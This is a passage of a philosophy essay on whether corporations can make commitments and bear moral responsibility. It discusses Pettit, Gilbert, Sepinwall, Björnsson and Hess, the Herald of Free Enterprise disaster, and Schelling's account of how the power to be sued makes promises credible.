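
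### Answering for the truth

Townsend objects that Pettit has misdescribed what people commit themselves to when they speak. In Townsend's example, a man named Per says that Oslo is south of Bergen. Townsend thinks Per is now answerable for whether that is true. Anyone he tells can challenge him, and he has to reply with reasons for thinking it is. On Pettit's account, Per has committed himself only to having the belief. As far as his avowal goes, he would be at fault if he told somebody else that Oslo was north of Bergen, but not if he was sincere and consistent but mistaken.

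Suppose the company announces that there is no mercury in the riverbed, sincerely believes it, and acts accordingly for years. Then a university laboratory finds some. On Pettit's account of avowal, the company has no failure to excuse, because it did hold the belief it avowed. But it told the town something false, and people who let their children swim in the river will want to know what samples it took before the announcement. Pettit's account does not explain why the company should have to answer them.

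The objection has less force against pledges. Pettit says that a group pledges to act in a certain way, so a company that sincerely intends for ten years to clean up the river but never does has broken its pledge on his account too. Townsend follows another philosopher, Richard Moran, for whom a person who promises to do something is committed to doing it, not just to intending it. The two accounts may still differ over practical excuses. If the state refuses the dredging permit, Pettit's company has kept its intention and has a good excuse. On Townsend's preferred view, the company has also said something false about the river, and it may owe the town a second attempt or some other remedy.

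Townsend suggests that Pettit's account may suit companies better than people, because corporate spokespeople spend much of their time presenting an official picture of where the company stands. He treats this as a problem for Pettit, who wants companies to count as persons for the same reason that people do. But Townsend accepts that groups can make commitments about the world. He says that a government that promises stricter gun control commits itself to providing it, and the public may rebuke it if it doesn't. So on his view the paper company still makes a promise, but the promise is about something different.

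### Control from outside

Townsend's other objection concerns how people make up their minds. In his reconstruction, Pettit describes three ways people control their own attitudes. They can check their beliefs for consistency, look for more evidence, and use techniques of self-control. Someone who has concluded that eating meat is wrong, but finds the conviction slipping, can shop only in meat-free stores and avoid meals with friends who eat meat.

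Townsend says that this makes people bystanders to their own minds, who set a process going and wait to see which beliefs come out. A gambler may well have to manage herself in this way if she knows that black is no more likely after a run of red but feels at the table that it must be. In Townsend's view, she needs to because she has failed to make up her mind. Someone who considers a claim and concludes that it is true has normally already formed the belief, and has nothing further to do. Moran describes such a person as the author of her beliefs.

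Townsend thinks groups that vote are always in the gambler's position. Board members can influence the company's view, but they see it from outside, as something their votes will produce. He contrasts this with a couple deciding how much screen time to allow their child. They could each form an opinion and then negotiate, or they could work out together what the evidence is and what it supports. If they reason together and settle on two hours a week, the belief is theirs as soon as they reach it.

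Townsend is too hard on voting here. When the straw vote turns up a contradiction, the members have to discuss which of their earlier votes to reject, and they can do this by asking again whether the claims are true. Townsend himself describes them re-assessing the propositions in the light of the evidence. It is also unclear whether his alternative would work in a large organisation. He admits that he has not explained how much agreement shared deliberation requires, or how such groups would avoid the discursive dilemma.

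Control from outside may work better for a town that wants a clean river. Someone who shops only in meat-free stores may keep to her diet more reliably than someone who relies on conviction, and a company that has set aside the dredging money is more likely to dredge than one whose directors are merely convinced they should. But if Townsend is right, a company that manages itself this way does not relate to its commitments as people normally relate to theirs. His objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that companies can make themselves reliable, but more to weaken the claim that they are persons in the same sense as people.

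Townsend (2013), *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group could begin to manage itself. On Pettit's account, a collection of people becomes an agent by taking steps to keep its collective views rational. But if the group itself has to take those steps, it must already be an agent. Pettit's partial answer is that individuals can each pledge to follow a plan for acting together. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's standing as a person also depends on whether other people recognise it as one. In the river case, this would mean the announcement binds the company partly because the town, the banks and the courts treat it as the company's word.

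### Saying "we"

The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid argues that corporations can make commitments in the first person only in extremely limited circumstances. Somebody who says "I intend to clean up the river" speaks with special authority about her own mind and commits herself by saying it, rather than describing a person who happens to be herself. When a member of a corporation says "we intend to clean up the river", her words resemble a first-person commitment but normally lack its full authority.

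Schmid (2014), in *Plural self-awareness*, argues that people can share a sense of "us" that helps make up a common mind, just as self-awareness helps make up an individual one. But he holds that the authority of the first person singular "has no equivalent in the plural case".

A person can state a company's intention without caring whether the company carries it out. An engineer at a paper company can say, "We intend to clean up the river, but I couldn't care less whether we do," and make sense. If she said the same about an intention of her own, her listeners would doubt that she had it. She may also be wrong about what the company intends, for example if the board changed the plan that morning and nobody told her. Someone with more authority, such as the chief executive, is less likely to be wrong. But the chief executive's authority comes from the company's rules and other people's willingness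 to follow them, and she too can announce a plan she doesn't care about.

Pettit can accept most of this, because avowals and pledges, as he describes them, require only that the company be unable to use certain excuses. It is a bigger problem for the argument from corporations, because Haugeland described existential commitment as a first-person stance, and the river company has a rule about who may speak for it where a person would have such a stance. If Schmid is right, companies are poor evidence that anything without existential stakes could commit itself in Haugeland's sense, although they remain good evidence about promises.

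### Gilbert's joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from obligation. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* describes her view that several people become a collective agent when, and only when, they jointly commit to act as a single body. For example, two people who walk together become jointly committed when each openly expresses willingness to do her part and both know this. The commitment belongs to both of them together and is more than two private resolutions. It carries rights and obligations from the beginning, so if one of them wanders off without a word, she wrongs the other.

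Pettit mentions the debate between Gilbert and Bratman over whether acting together requires commitment of this sort, but he doesn't take sides because he uses "commitment" differently. As a result, he can say only that a director who secretly works against the cleanup makes the company's word less reliable, while Gilbert can also explain why she wrongs the other directors.

Gilbert's view fits a small board better than a whole company. Directors who discuss the river and each say they are willing to clean it up meet her condition. A night-shift worker who needs the wages may never have expressed willingness to do anything about the river, and may not have heard of the plan. Pettit asks only that workers knowingly go along with what the company requires of them, which describes most employees more accurately.

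A joint commitment among the directors also gives rights to the directors, not to the town. Gilbert's idea could cover the town if the company and the council had committed themselves together, perhaps by signing an agreement. A company that simply makes an announcement has not done this.

Scanlon's account of promises gives a simpler way to get from the company's pledge to an obligation towards the town. He traces the wrong of breaking a promise to the expectations it raised. A pledge in Pettit's sense is an attempt to raise such expectations, and the company made its pledge because it wanted the town to rely on it. If Scanlon's principle applies to companies, the company owes the town a clean river, even if nobody at the mill cares about it. Someone who thinks only a being capable of guilt can wrong anyone will reply that the principle applies to the directors and not to the company.

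## Can a corporation without feelings be responsible?

Pettit thinks that if the paper company abandons its cleanup, the town can complain about the company itself, not only its directors. He argues that corporations are conversable, meaning that people can give them reasons and get reasons back, and that any conversable agent is fit to be held responsible for what it does. This fitness is a standing capacity, which an ordinary adult has even when she does nothing wrong and a newborn baby lacks even if he causes harm.

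List and Pettit break the capacity down into three conditions:

- **Normative judgment.** The agent faces a choice that matters morally and can judge which options are right and which are wrong.
- **Knowledge.** The agent has the information it needs to make that judgment, or can get it.
- **Control.** The agent can choose on the basis of the judgment.

The robot that sets bottles upright is an agent, but it fails the condition of normative judgment. It may knock a bottle onto somebody's foot, but it cannot judge that doing so was bad. A host who serves wine with no way to find out that it is poisoned lacks the required knowledge, and a sleepwalker lacks control.

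A board that can vote on whether dredging will cost ten million can also vote on whether leaving the waste would wrong the town. Some companies never consider such moral questions, but List and Pettit regard this as a design fault that the companies' members could correct. Staff supply the knowledge for these decisions. One person samples the mud, another logs complaints from anglers, and the company's procedures determine whether the results reach the people who decide.

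Control is harder to explain. When a worker opens the valve that lets the waste out, his hand is under his own control, and it isn't obvious how it could also be under the company's. Pettit compares the company to boiling water in a sealed flask. The flask cracks because a particular molecule hits a weak spot hard enough, but the boiling explains the crack too, because at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to do it. Similarly, the worker's choice explains why he opened the valve, and the company's decision explains why somebody did, since the foreman would have sent someone else if the worker had refused. Both are therefore responsible, the worker for opening the valve and the company for arranging things so that somebody would.

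The comparison holds only when the company made the outcome likely. If a worker dumps waste on his own initiative, against rules the company enforces, the company has an excuse.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck as the ship picked up speed, and it capsized just outside the harbour, killing 193 people.

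The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun saw that they were open but didn't think closing them was part of his duties. The chief officer had to make sure somebody closed them. He thought he saw the assistant bosun coming, and left for the bridge, where he was also supposed to be before sailing. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Under the company's system, he assumed they were shut unless somebody told him otherwise, and nobody did.

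Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, found fault with the captain, the chief officer, the assistant bosun and the managers on shore. Another of the company's ferries had sailed with its doors open in 1983. Captains had since asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers had joked about the idea, and had also pressed crews to leave Zeebrugge early. Sheen wrote that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

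Sheen suspended the captain's certificate for one year and the chief officer's for two. Prosecutors later charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. At the trial in 1990 the judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but the law then required prosecutors to show that a senior person who embodied the company was personally guilty of the crime. They could not add together the smaller failings of several people. The judge directed the jury to acquit the company and its senior staff, and nobody went to prison. In 2007 Parliament replaced this test for companies with one based on how an organisation managed its activities.

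Pettit uses the case to illustrate what he sees as a responsibility gap, or a shortfall in individual responsibility. If one man had owned and run the ferry, sailed once before with the doors open, refused to buy a cheap warning light, and hurried out of port without checking, most people would blame him heavily for the deaths. The ferry company had much the same failings, but they were spread over many people, each of whom could plead tiredness, another duty or reliance on a colleague. Pettit concludes that people should hold the company responsible, along with any individuals who deserve it. Otherwise, he warns, people could do harm through groups arranged so that each member had an excuse. He also thinks that holding a group responsible may help to make it responsible.

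The company seems to meet the three conditions. It could judge that sailing with open doors was wrong, because it had given crew members the job of preventing this. It had the relevant information from the 1983 sailing and the captains' requests. It could have acted on this information, since it fitted indicator lights to the sister ships soon after the disaster.

The case is weaker evidence for a gap in moral responsibility than for a gap in the law. The acquittals show that prosecutors could not prove manslaughter against anyone under a narrow test. The managers who laughed off the warning light may still have deserved much moral blame, and if they did, the company has less left to answer for.

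### Acting through other people

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, thinks there is nothing for the company to answer for. He argued in 1983 that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do, and his reasoning went roughly like this:

1. An agent is morally responsible for an act only if the act originates in that agent, who must both form the intention and carry it out by moving his or her own body.
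2. Whenever a company acts, the people who work for it make the movements.
3. So a company is never morally responsible for an act.

Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the death without touching the victim, which casts doubt on premise 1. Velasquez can reply that the client is responsible for the hiring, which he did himself. This reply doesn't work for a company, because a person has to sign its contracts and give its orders. Premise 1 therefore excludes companies from the start, and a functionalist about agency has little reason to accept it.

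In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez attacked a main argument for treating the company as a separate moral agent. He traced it to the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of each of its parts. A crowd can fill a hall that none of its members could fill alone, but this doesn't make the crowd something over and above the people in it. Likewise, "the ferry company was to blame" could be true and "the bosun was to blame" false even if the company is only people and their arrangements. This is a good reason not to infer a separate agent from a gap in individual blame. His objection does not affect the argument from the three conditions, which starts with what the company can judge, know and control.

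A later argument is harder to answer because it grants that companies have all these capacities. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that nobody can still justifiably blame a company for any particular act, and they conclude that companies are a poor model for AI responsibility.

Sometimes the members who brought about a company's act are responsible for it. Bhargava and Velasquez think the company then has an excuse, because it could act only through its members and had no way to reject what they put into it. They compare it to a person who has to commit a crime because an evil neuroscientist has altered his brain.

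Comparing an organised group to the neuroscientist's victim works badly, because the neuroscientist bypasses the victim's ordinary way of deciding, while a company's directors are part of its ordinary way of deciding. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, point out that a person's choices also depend entirely on events in her brain, which doesn't excuse her as long as her own commitments and reasoning shape those events. The company's position is similar if its rules and past decisions largely shape what its members do at work. They add that when one person hires another to do something wrong, people often hold both responsible, so blaming a director doesn't rule out blaming the company.

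In the remaining cases, no member is responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez deny that a bad outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. Suppose a museum visitor finds that somebody has spray-painted a Mondrian. The visitor is capable of vandalism, but this does not make him the vandal, even if he had wanted to do it. In another of their examples, a mafia boss plans to shoot a rival at a wedding, but his toddler finds a real gun, takes it for a toy and kills the man first. The boss intended to kill him, and somebody close to the boss caused the death, but the boss did not commit the murder.

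They are right that defenders of corporate responsibility need to explain how the company's attitudes led to the harm. For the *Herald* this is fairly easy. The captain sailed because the company's system required him to treat silence as a sign that the doors were shut, and he had no warning light because managers had refused to install one. The company can be responsible without having intended the capsize, just as a careless driver can be responsible for a crash he didn't intend.

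Bhargava and Velasquez also complain that accounts of corporate responsibility don't allow for excuses. They imagine that a foreign government planted a mole in the oil company BP and that the mole caused an oil spill. BP would not be to blame, but they doubt that defenders of these accounts could explain why. The three conditions give a reason, because if BP had taken sensible precautions, it neither knew about the mole nor controlled what he did.

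They then ask for a case in which a group has an excuse for a bad act that does not simply mirror its members' attitudes. The three workers who voted on an electrical guard can provide one. Their company buys the guard although every worker opposes the purchase. Suppose the manufacturer forged the guard's safety certificate, and the guard starts a fire in the workshop next door. The company did something harmful that none of its members favoured, and it has an excuse, because the forger misled it about one of its reasons for the purchase.

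Velasquez also worries that when courts punish a company, they hurt innocent employees, customers and shareholders, while the people who made the decision may escape. The philosopher John Hasnas grants that collective punishment may deter wrongdoing but calls it unjust. These are reasons to be careful about punishing companies, but a court could still find a ferry company to blame and fine it lightly to spare its deckhands.

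If Velasquez is right about acts, Merck never promised the tablets, because promising is an act. Vagelos and the colleagues who approved the plan made the promise, and his successors inherited a policy that they had not promised to follow. Strategic commitment would still be possible, since the company would have money and a good name to lose. So would contractual debts, since the law can assign a debt to almost anything. A dead man's estate, for example, owes money to his creditors although it never undertook anything. A company would similarly have debts that other people had incurred in its name. The defence of corporate commitment therefore has to answer Velasquez's objection as well as Ludwig's, and the case against premise 1 matters as much for promises as for blame.

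### Resentment and guilt

The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall allows that a corporation may be a moral agent but denies that anyone can properly blame it. Her argument belongs to a tradition that started with the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson approached responsibility through the feelings we have about how people treat one another, which he called reactive attitudes. They include resentment towards someone who has wronged us, indignation on behalf of others, guilt about our own conduct, and gratitude.

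Reactive attitudes respond to what Strawson called the quality of a person's will, meaning the goodwill, ill will or indifference behind what he does. If a passenger steps on a woman's foot because the train lurches, it hurts as much as if he had done it out of spite, but she has no reason to resent him. Strawson contrasted these attitudes with an objective attitude, which people take towards someone they regard as unable to take part in ordinary relationships, such as a person with severe delusions. They may restrain him, treat him or keep out of his way, but they do not resent him.

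People do feel indignant at companies, and they write angry emails, organise boycotts and sign petitions. *Corporate Moral Credit* applies Strawson's idea to companies and relates customers' trust, appreciation and gratitude to the motives behind what a company does. Those motives can be mixed, so a firm that makes money by doing good may still deserve some credit. But having these feelings does not make them appropriate, since people also get angry at printers, which are not responsible for anything.

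Sepinwall's reason for thinking that blame is inappropriate here runs as follows:

1. To blame someone is partly to try to make them feel guilty.
2. Only a being with emotions can feel guilty.
3. Corporations have no emotions.
4. So it makes no sense to blame corporations.

As Sepinwall put it to Wharton Magazine, "What sense is there in blaming this entity that can't experience guilt?" Her earlier essay *The Unemotional Corporation* (2014) describes guilt as a physical experience, including a sinking feeling in the stomach and an internal cringe, and suggests that inflicting it may be a large part of the purpose of blame.

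Amy Sepinwall does not want companies to escape punishment. In a 2021 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she said that the state may punish a human adult only if he is guilty, however well the punishment would deter. Because a corporation is not a moral person, a court need only show that punishing it is likely to deter. She also said it can make sense to damage a company, for instance by barring it from public contracts, to punish the senior managers whose project it is. So on her view, a company's lack of feeling makes it easier to justify punishing it.

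Premise 1 is the most doubtful. A victim who blames someone may also want to put the wrong on record, warn others or get it repaired, and a town that blames a paper company could want all of these things. Some people also seem to feel no guilt. Björnsson and Hess mention Joel Bakan's argument that many corporations fit the profile of a psychopath. If Sepinwall is right, nobody can properly blame a psychopath either, and some philosophers accept this. Others would say that a man who defrauds a widow is to blame whether or not he can feel bad about it.

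Most of this does not affect whether a company can be held to a commitment. The town can demand a clean river, sue for the cost of dredging or refuse to renew the lease whether or not the company feels guilty, and a company without feelings can still do the cleanup. But if owing someone something includes being open to their resentment, a broken corporate pledge leaves the town with a claim and nobody to be angry with, except perhaps the directors.

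Sepinwall's deeper argument, in the 2014 essay, is that an agent needs emotion to know right from wrong, because it has to imagine how its act would feel to the person affected, which requires remembering a similar experience. If so, a company fails the condition of normative judgment and could not understand its promise to the town as a person would. The natural reply is that a company can use its staff's understanding, just as it uses their eyesight to inspect the river. This reply succeeds only if the staff's understanding influences the company's decisions.

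### Counterparts of guilt

Björnsson and Hess accept for the sake of argument that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation. They then ask what guilt contributes to moral agency, and whether something else could contribute the same thing. They leave open whether a company could feel guilt. They also accept that finding guilty feelings among the staff would not help. As LeBar (2019) stresses, they have to show that the collective itself has the relevant capacities.

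Björnsson and Hess list what normally goes with guilt. A guilty person believes that she is to blame, dwells on it, and feels sad or angry with herself. She is inclined to apologise, put up with harsh treatment, pay compensation and change her ways, and at least part of this is not calculated to benefit her. A company can obviously do many of these things, such as apologise and pay compensation. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Russell, they pick out two further effects of guilt that a company might seem unable to match, but that any counterpart of guilt must have. Guilt motivates a person directly, without any thought of sanctions, and it keeps her attention on the wrong when other matters compete for it.

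| In a person | In a company |
|---|---|
| She believes that she is to blame | It adopts the position that it is to blame, for instance by a vote of the board |
| This belief moves her to make amends, even at a cost | Its policies require amends whenever it has accepted blame, even at a cost |
| Guilt keeps the wrong in her mind | It gives authority to staff who notice such wrongs, and uses training, promotions and penalties to keep the others attentive |
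| Guilt hurts | Its new values clash with its old plans and habits, which disrupts its work |

Their example is an invented chemical manufacturer called Acme. A competitor, B-Corp, accuses Acme of polluting a river with its new production line, and there is a public outcry. Acme investigates and finds that the line lacks certain safety measures and seems to be using too much solvent. The board votes unanimously to accept responsibility. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant, donates to environmental causes connected with the river, and starts assessing the damage so it can repair it.

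Björnsson and Hess say all this could happen even if every employee privately believed that Acme had done nothing wrong. Employees would carry out the new policy as they had the old one. Others might become more careful without deciding to, and if their colleagues tolerated or encouraged this, care would become normal at Acme. In the story, the consultant then finds that the pollution came from B-Corp's own plant. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate. Björnsson and Hess count this response as a counterpart of indignation.

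Acme's remorse looks a lot like public relations, since it follows an outcry and includes well-publicised donations. Björnsson and Hess reply that even if a company adopted its policy of making amends to protect its image, it may now pay because it has concluded that it is to blame, without working out each time whether paying is wise. Human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful, and we don't usually consider it insincere for that reason. *Corporate Sincerity* offers a similar criterion, that a company's apology is sincere if the values it is meant to express guide what the company says and does.

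Cases where a company gains nothing by making amends can show whether it has a counterpart of guilt or only wants to protect its image. Suppose Acme's laboratory discovers a leak that no outsider knows about. If Acme apologises only to protect its image, it will fix the pipe and say nothing, but if it has a counterpart of guilt, it will tell the people downstream. Björnsson and Hess think many actual companies resemble Acme, but they leave the evidence to the business ethics literature and concede that some companies have no such mechanisms or only weak ones.

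Their treatment of pain is less convincing. They argue that indignant people want the wrongdoer to suffer because suffering is disruptive and unwanted, and that a company trying to change its values goes through unwanted disruption too. But changing a computer system is also disruptive and unwanted, and no victim would take satisfaction in that. They can still rely on their other answer, that an agent with the right motivation and attention is a proper target of indignation whether or not it feels pain.

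Pettit's account of pledges gives the paper company little reason to dredge if it means to close the mill in the seventh year. A corporate counterpart of guilt would fill this gap, because a company whose policies require it to keep its word, or to make amends if it fails, has a reason that does not depend on future business. But that reason lasts only as long as the policies, which the board can vote to repeal. Björnsson and Hess say it would be no surprise if Acme weakened its commitment to the environment once that commitment became very expensive.

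Björnsson and Hess reply in the same way to the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, who had worried that companies cannot care about other people or about the moral quality of what they do. They say that the caring a moral agent needs consists of noticing what matters morally, responding to it without calculation, and, after failing to respond, examining oneself and changing one's priorities. They think Acme can do all of these. Haugeland's followers would deny that this amounts to caring, and Björnsson and Hess would ask what purpose the missing element serves. Björnsson and Hess have the stronger argument about promises, because the town needs the company to notice its failures and correct them. Their argument does not carry over to Haugeland's existential commitment, because he defined it by the stance a person takes and not by what the stance accomplishes.

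Acme also depends on its staff more than the story suggests. To keep its attention on moral matters, Björnsson and Hess recommend that it hire people with a good practical understanding of responsibility and guilt, who have presumably felt guilty themselves. They also agree with Russell that a company's reactions will normally be deeper if its employees share them, though they think the reactions can be robust enough without this. Acme therefore shows that a company's guilt can work without the company feeling anything, but not that the same procedures would work if nobody in the company could feel guilt.

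### Consciousness

Sepinwall's premise that corporations have no feelings would be false if companies were conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, since it is a complex physical system that processes information and responds to its surroundings much as conscious animals do. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively argues that group agents are not conscious, in the sense that there is nothing it is like to be one.

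List relies on neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. In this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, by affecting one another, carry more information as a whole than they do separately. If one system contains another, only the more integrated one is conscious. The billions of neurons in a director's brain affect one another constantly and within milliseconds, while the directors exchange a few thousand words at a monthly meeting. Each director's brain is therefore far more integrated than the board, so the theory implies that the directors are conscious and the board and the company are not.

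The argument is no stronger than the theory, which is controversial. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Other theories could give a different result. Bernard Baars, for instance, links consciousness to information being broadcast widely to the systems that guide behaviour. Björnsson and Hess observe that large organisations do something like this when reports circulate among departments, managers and the board, but they conclude that a company can get the benefits of shared information without being conscious.

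List and Pettit can accept that companies feel nothing because none of their three conditions for responsibility includes experience. A company needs to judge that leaving the waste would be wrong, know that it is there and be able to remove it. Anyone who thinks responsibility requires feeling has to add a fourth condition and justify it. Sepinwall argues that blame is pointless without guilt, and Björnsson and Hess reply that other things can serve guilt's useful functions. In *Corporate Moral Responsibility*, a review of the debate, Sepinwall (2016) observes that the two sides disagree less about what corporations are like than about what moral agency requires. If that is right, proving that companies lack consciousness would do little to settle the dispute over blame.

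Such a proof would matter more for what people owe to companies. List thinks that lacking consciousness affects the normative status of group agents, because a thing that experiences nothing has no welfare that others could harm. A company could then have duties to the town without having the kind of rights people have for their own sake. If the town's courts dissolved the paper company for breaking its pledge, they would have to consider the workers, the shareholders and the pensioners, but they would not harm the company itself.

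## When pressure from outside makes a commitment

A town can take a paper company to court, even though it cannot make the company feel guilty. According to Premise 3 of the argument from corporations, companies' commitments are real partly because of lawsuits, fines and loss of reputation. This could mean that outside pressure makes a company keep commitments it already has on other grounds, or that being exposed to such pressure is part of what it is for a company to be committed.

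### The right to be sued

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argues that a corporation's right to be sued is the power to make a promise. Textbooks list this right among the legal privileges of corporations, along with the right to sue, even though nobody wants to be sued. Schelling explains that a company nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other side would have no remedy if the company broke its word. The right looks like a liability once a lawsuit arrives, but without it the company might not have received the loan.

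Schelling's example of someone who lacks this power is a kidnapper's prisoner. The kidnapper would like to let the prisoner go, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him. But once the prisoner is free, nothing stops him from going to the police, and both know it. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might bind himself by confessing to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail.

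The paper company has the same problem when it asks the town to renew its lease. Suppose the lease is worth $70 million to the company and cleaning up the river costs $40 million. The town has to sign first, and it would rather lose the mill than renew the lease and keep a dirty river. If nobody can enforce the company's promise to clean up, the company can save $40 million by skipping the cleanup once it has the lease. The town foresees this and refuses to sign, so the company gets nothing.

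Now suppose the town can sue, with a 60% chance of winning a $100 million penalty. Breaking the promise would cost the company $60 million on average, leaving it with $10 million, compared with $30 million if it kept its word. The company therefore has reason to dredge, and the town can safely sign. The company is $30 million better off because the town can sue it, and it never pays the penalty.

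Schelling's book describes the same structure as a game between two players, North and East. Both would rather cooperate than cheat each other, but whoever moves second gains by cheating. If one of them can bind himself not to cheat, the other can safely move first. If they have to move at the same time, both must be able to make promises that somebody will enforce.

This reasoning fits into a formula. A promise is credible when

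*pF + R > G*

where *p* is the chance of enforcement, *F* is the penalty, *R* is what the promisor would lose in reputation, and *G* is the gain from breaking the promise. The table gives some variations on the river case, in millions of dollars.

| Case | *p* | *F* | *R* | *pF + R* | *G* | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 60% | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 | dredges |
| Weaker courts | 30% | 100 | 0 | 30 | 40 | stops |
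| Weaker courts, but customers are watching | 30% | 100 | 15 | 45 | 40 | dredges |
| Dredging costs twice as much | 60% | 100 | 0 | 60 | 80 | stops |

If the company has no reputation to lose, a $100 million penalty makes its promise credible only when the chance of enforcement is above 40%. If the town has an 80% chance of noticing the breach and a 75% chance of then winning in court, the chance of enforcement is 60%. But if the company discounts future money at 7% a year, a $100 million penalty paid in ten years is worth about $51 million today. A 60% chance of paying it comes to about $30 million, which is less than the company would save by not dredging. The formula also assumes that the company could pay, and Schelling mentions that a contractor with no assets may be unable to strike a bargain at all.

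Some promises are hard to enforce because nobody can tell whether they were kept. Schelling's examples include a voter who sells his vote in a secret election and a country that agrees to increase its exports "as much as possible". The usual remedy is to base the agreement on something people can measure, even if it isn't quite what they want. The town might require mercury to be below a certain level at twenty named spots in the riverbed. This makes enforcement more likely, but it gives the company no reason to clean the mud between the spots.

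Another remedy is to divide the promise into stages. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to cheat if the other pays first. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever risks more than one contribution. The town could likewise renew the lease one year at a time as each stretch of river is finished. A company that wants next year's lease has a reason to do this year's dredging, and the town risks only one year's work.

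In the formula, nearly all of Merck's loss from breaking its 1987 pledge would probably have to be reputational, because health ministries that receive the tablets free would have a hard time suing for more. If Merck has kept donating because the damage to its reputation would exceed the cost of the tablets, the formula fully explains its behaviour. But Merck would have behaved the same way if its directors had simply considered the matter settled because the company had promised.

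### The bad man

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that lawyers should ignore this difference. In an 1897 lecture, "The Path of the Law", he advised anyone who wanted to know what the law was to look at it as a bad man does. A bad man doesn't care about right and wrong, but he wants to stay out of jail and keep his money, so he needs to know what the courts will do to him. The duty to keep a contract, Holmes said, is only a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it. On this view, the paper company owed the town either a clean river or the money, and could choose which to provide.

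The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that Holmes had left out how rules look to people who accept them. Someone who watched traffic long enough could predict that cars would stop at red lights and that drivers who didn't would get into trouble. This observer would see a red light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while most drivers treat it as a signal to stop. Hart called the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. He added that a judge cannot decide a case by predicting what the courts will do, since the judge is the court and wants to know what the rule requires.

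Hart drew a related distinction with the case of a gunman who orders a bank clerk to hand over the money. The clerk is obliged to comply, in the sense that he would be foolish to refuse, but he has no obligation to. A penalty alone can oblige a company only in the way the gunman obliges the clerk.

Hart denied that taking the internal point of view towards a rule requires any special feeling of compulsion. People who accept a rule treat it as a standard. They criticise themselves and others for breaking it, demand that people follow it, and think such criticism and demands are justified. They may accept the rule because they think it is morally right, but Hart allowed that they may also accept it out of habit, because others do, or because it serves their long-term interests. A company with the right procedures could do all of this.

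### Northmill and Southmill

Suppose two paper companies, Northmill and Southmill, have each pledged to clean up a river. Northmill's legal department lists the pledge as a risk, with a 60% chance of a $100 million loss. Southmill's board has ruled that only the town council can release the company from its pledge. Its finance department must budget for the cleanup as it budgets for wages, and its internal auditor must report any missed stage as a breach, even if nobody outside the company knows about it.

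As long as abandoning the cleanup would save only $40 million, both companies dredge, and the towns cannot tell them apart. Then the price of dredging doubles. Northmill's finance director compares a saving of $80 million with an expected loss of $60 million and recommends stopping. Southmill's finance director has to find another $40 million. If she can't, she can ask the council for more time or for a release.

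Asking for a release matters because Schelling distinguishes promises from threats by whether the recipient can cancel them. A threat works only if the person threatened cannot cancel it, since he always would, whereas the recipient of a promise can release the promisor. So a company treats its pledge as a promise, and not just as a plan with penalties attached, if its own rules leave the power to cancel it with the town.

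Southmill's rules also prevent certain questions from coming up. The finance department may look for cheaper dredgers, but it may not ask whether dredging is worth it. The philosopher Joseph Raz called the reason such a rule gives exclusionary, because it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Companies have many such rules. A purchasing manager who may not accept gifts from suppliers is not supposed to work out whether a particular gift would do any harm.

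A sceptic could say that Southmill has only replaced outside penalties with internal ones, since its staff follow the rule to keep their jobs. Many of them probably do, and Hart expected something similar in a legal system. He thought that ordinary citizens might obey the law for any reason, including fear, but that officials had to accept the basic rules as standards for their own conduct. Southmill can likewise survive a dredging crew that cares only about its wages. It might not survive an auditor and a board who all thought like the bad man, since they would suppress a report whenever they expected to get away with it.

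So a company's procedures can make a rule work as a reason, as long as enough of the people who run the procedures treat it as one. This gives some support to the organisational half of premise 3. The company may have the internal point of view only through its officers, but on a functional account this doesn't matter if the rule shapes what the company does.

### A monarch in a country of revolutionaries

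Another weakness of Southmill's rule is that the board made it and can repeal it. The directors could vote on Monday to take back the power of release and on Tuesday to stop dredging.

Haugeland faced a similar difficulty because he held that the authority of an existential commitment comes only from the person's own stance. In the version Crowell discusses, Rouse borrows an image from Kierkegaard and compares this authority to that of "a monarch in a country where revolution is legitimate". If subjects may rightly depose their monarch at any time, his commands bind them only as long as they go along with him. Similarly, if a person can release herself from a commitment whenever she likes, it is hard to see how it ever bound her.

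Crowell replies on Haugeland's behalf in three steps:

1. He concedes that a person can give up any particular role, as his lecturer might give up teaching, and that its standards then lose their hold on her.
2. He describes what Heidegger called anxiety, a condition in which none of a person's roles matters to her any more. Even then, what it means for her to be anyone at all remains a question for her. She cannot avoid treating her situation as something that may give her reasons to act one way or another, and she is responsible for which reasons she accepts.
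3. Nobody enacted this responsibility, so nobody can repeal it. Rouse's objection applies only to laws that somebody has made, including laws that people make for themselves.

Crowell adds that because people always live among others, responsibility for one's reasons includes having to answer to other people for them, even after a change of mind. He also thinks that once a person has taken up a role, others' claims on her outlast her passing whims.

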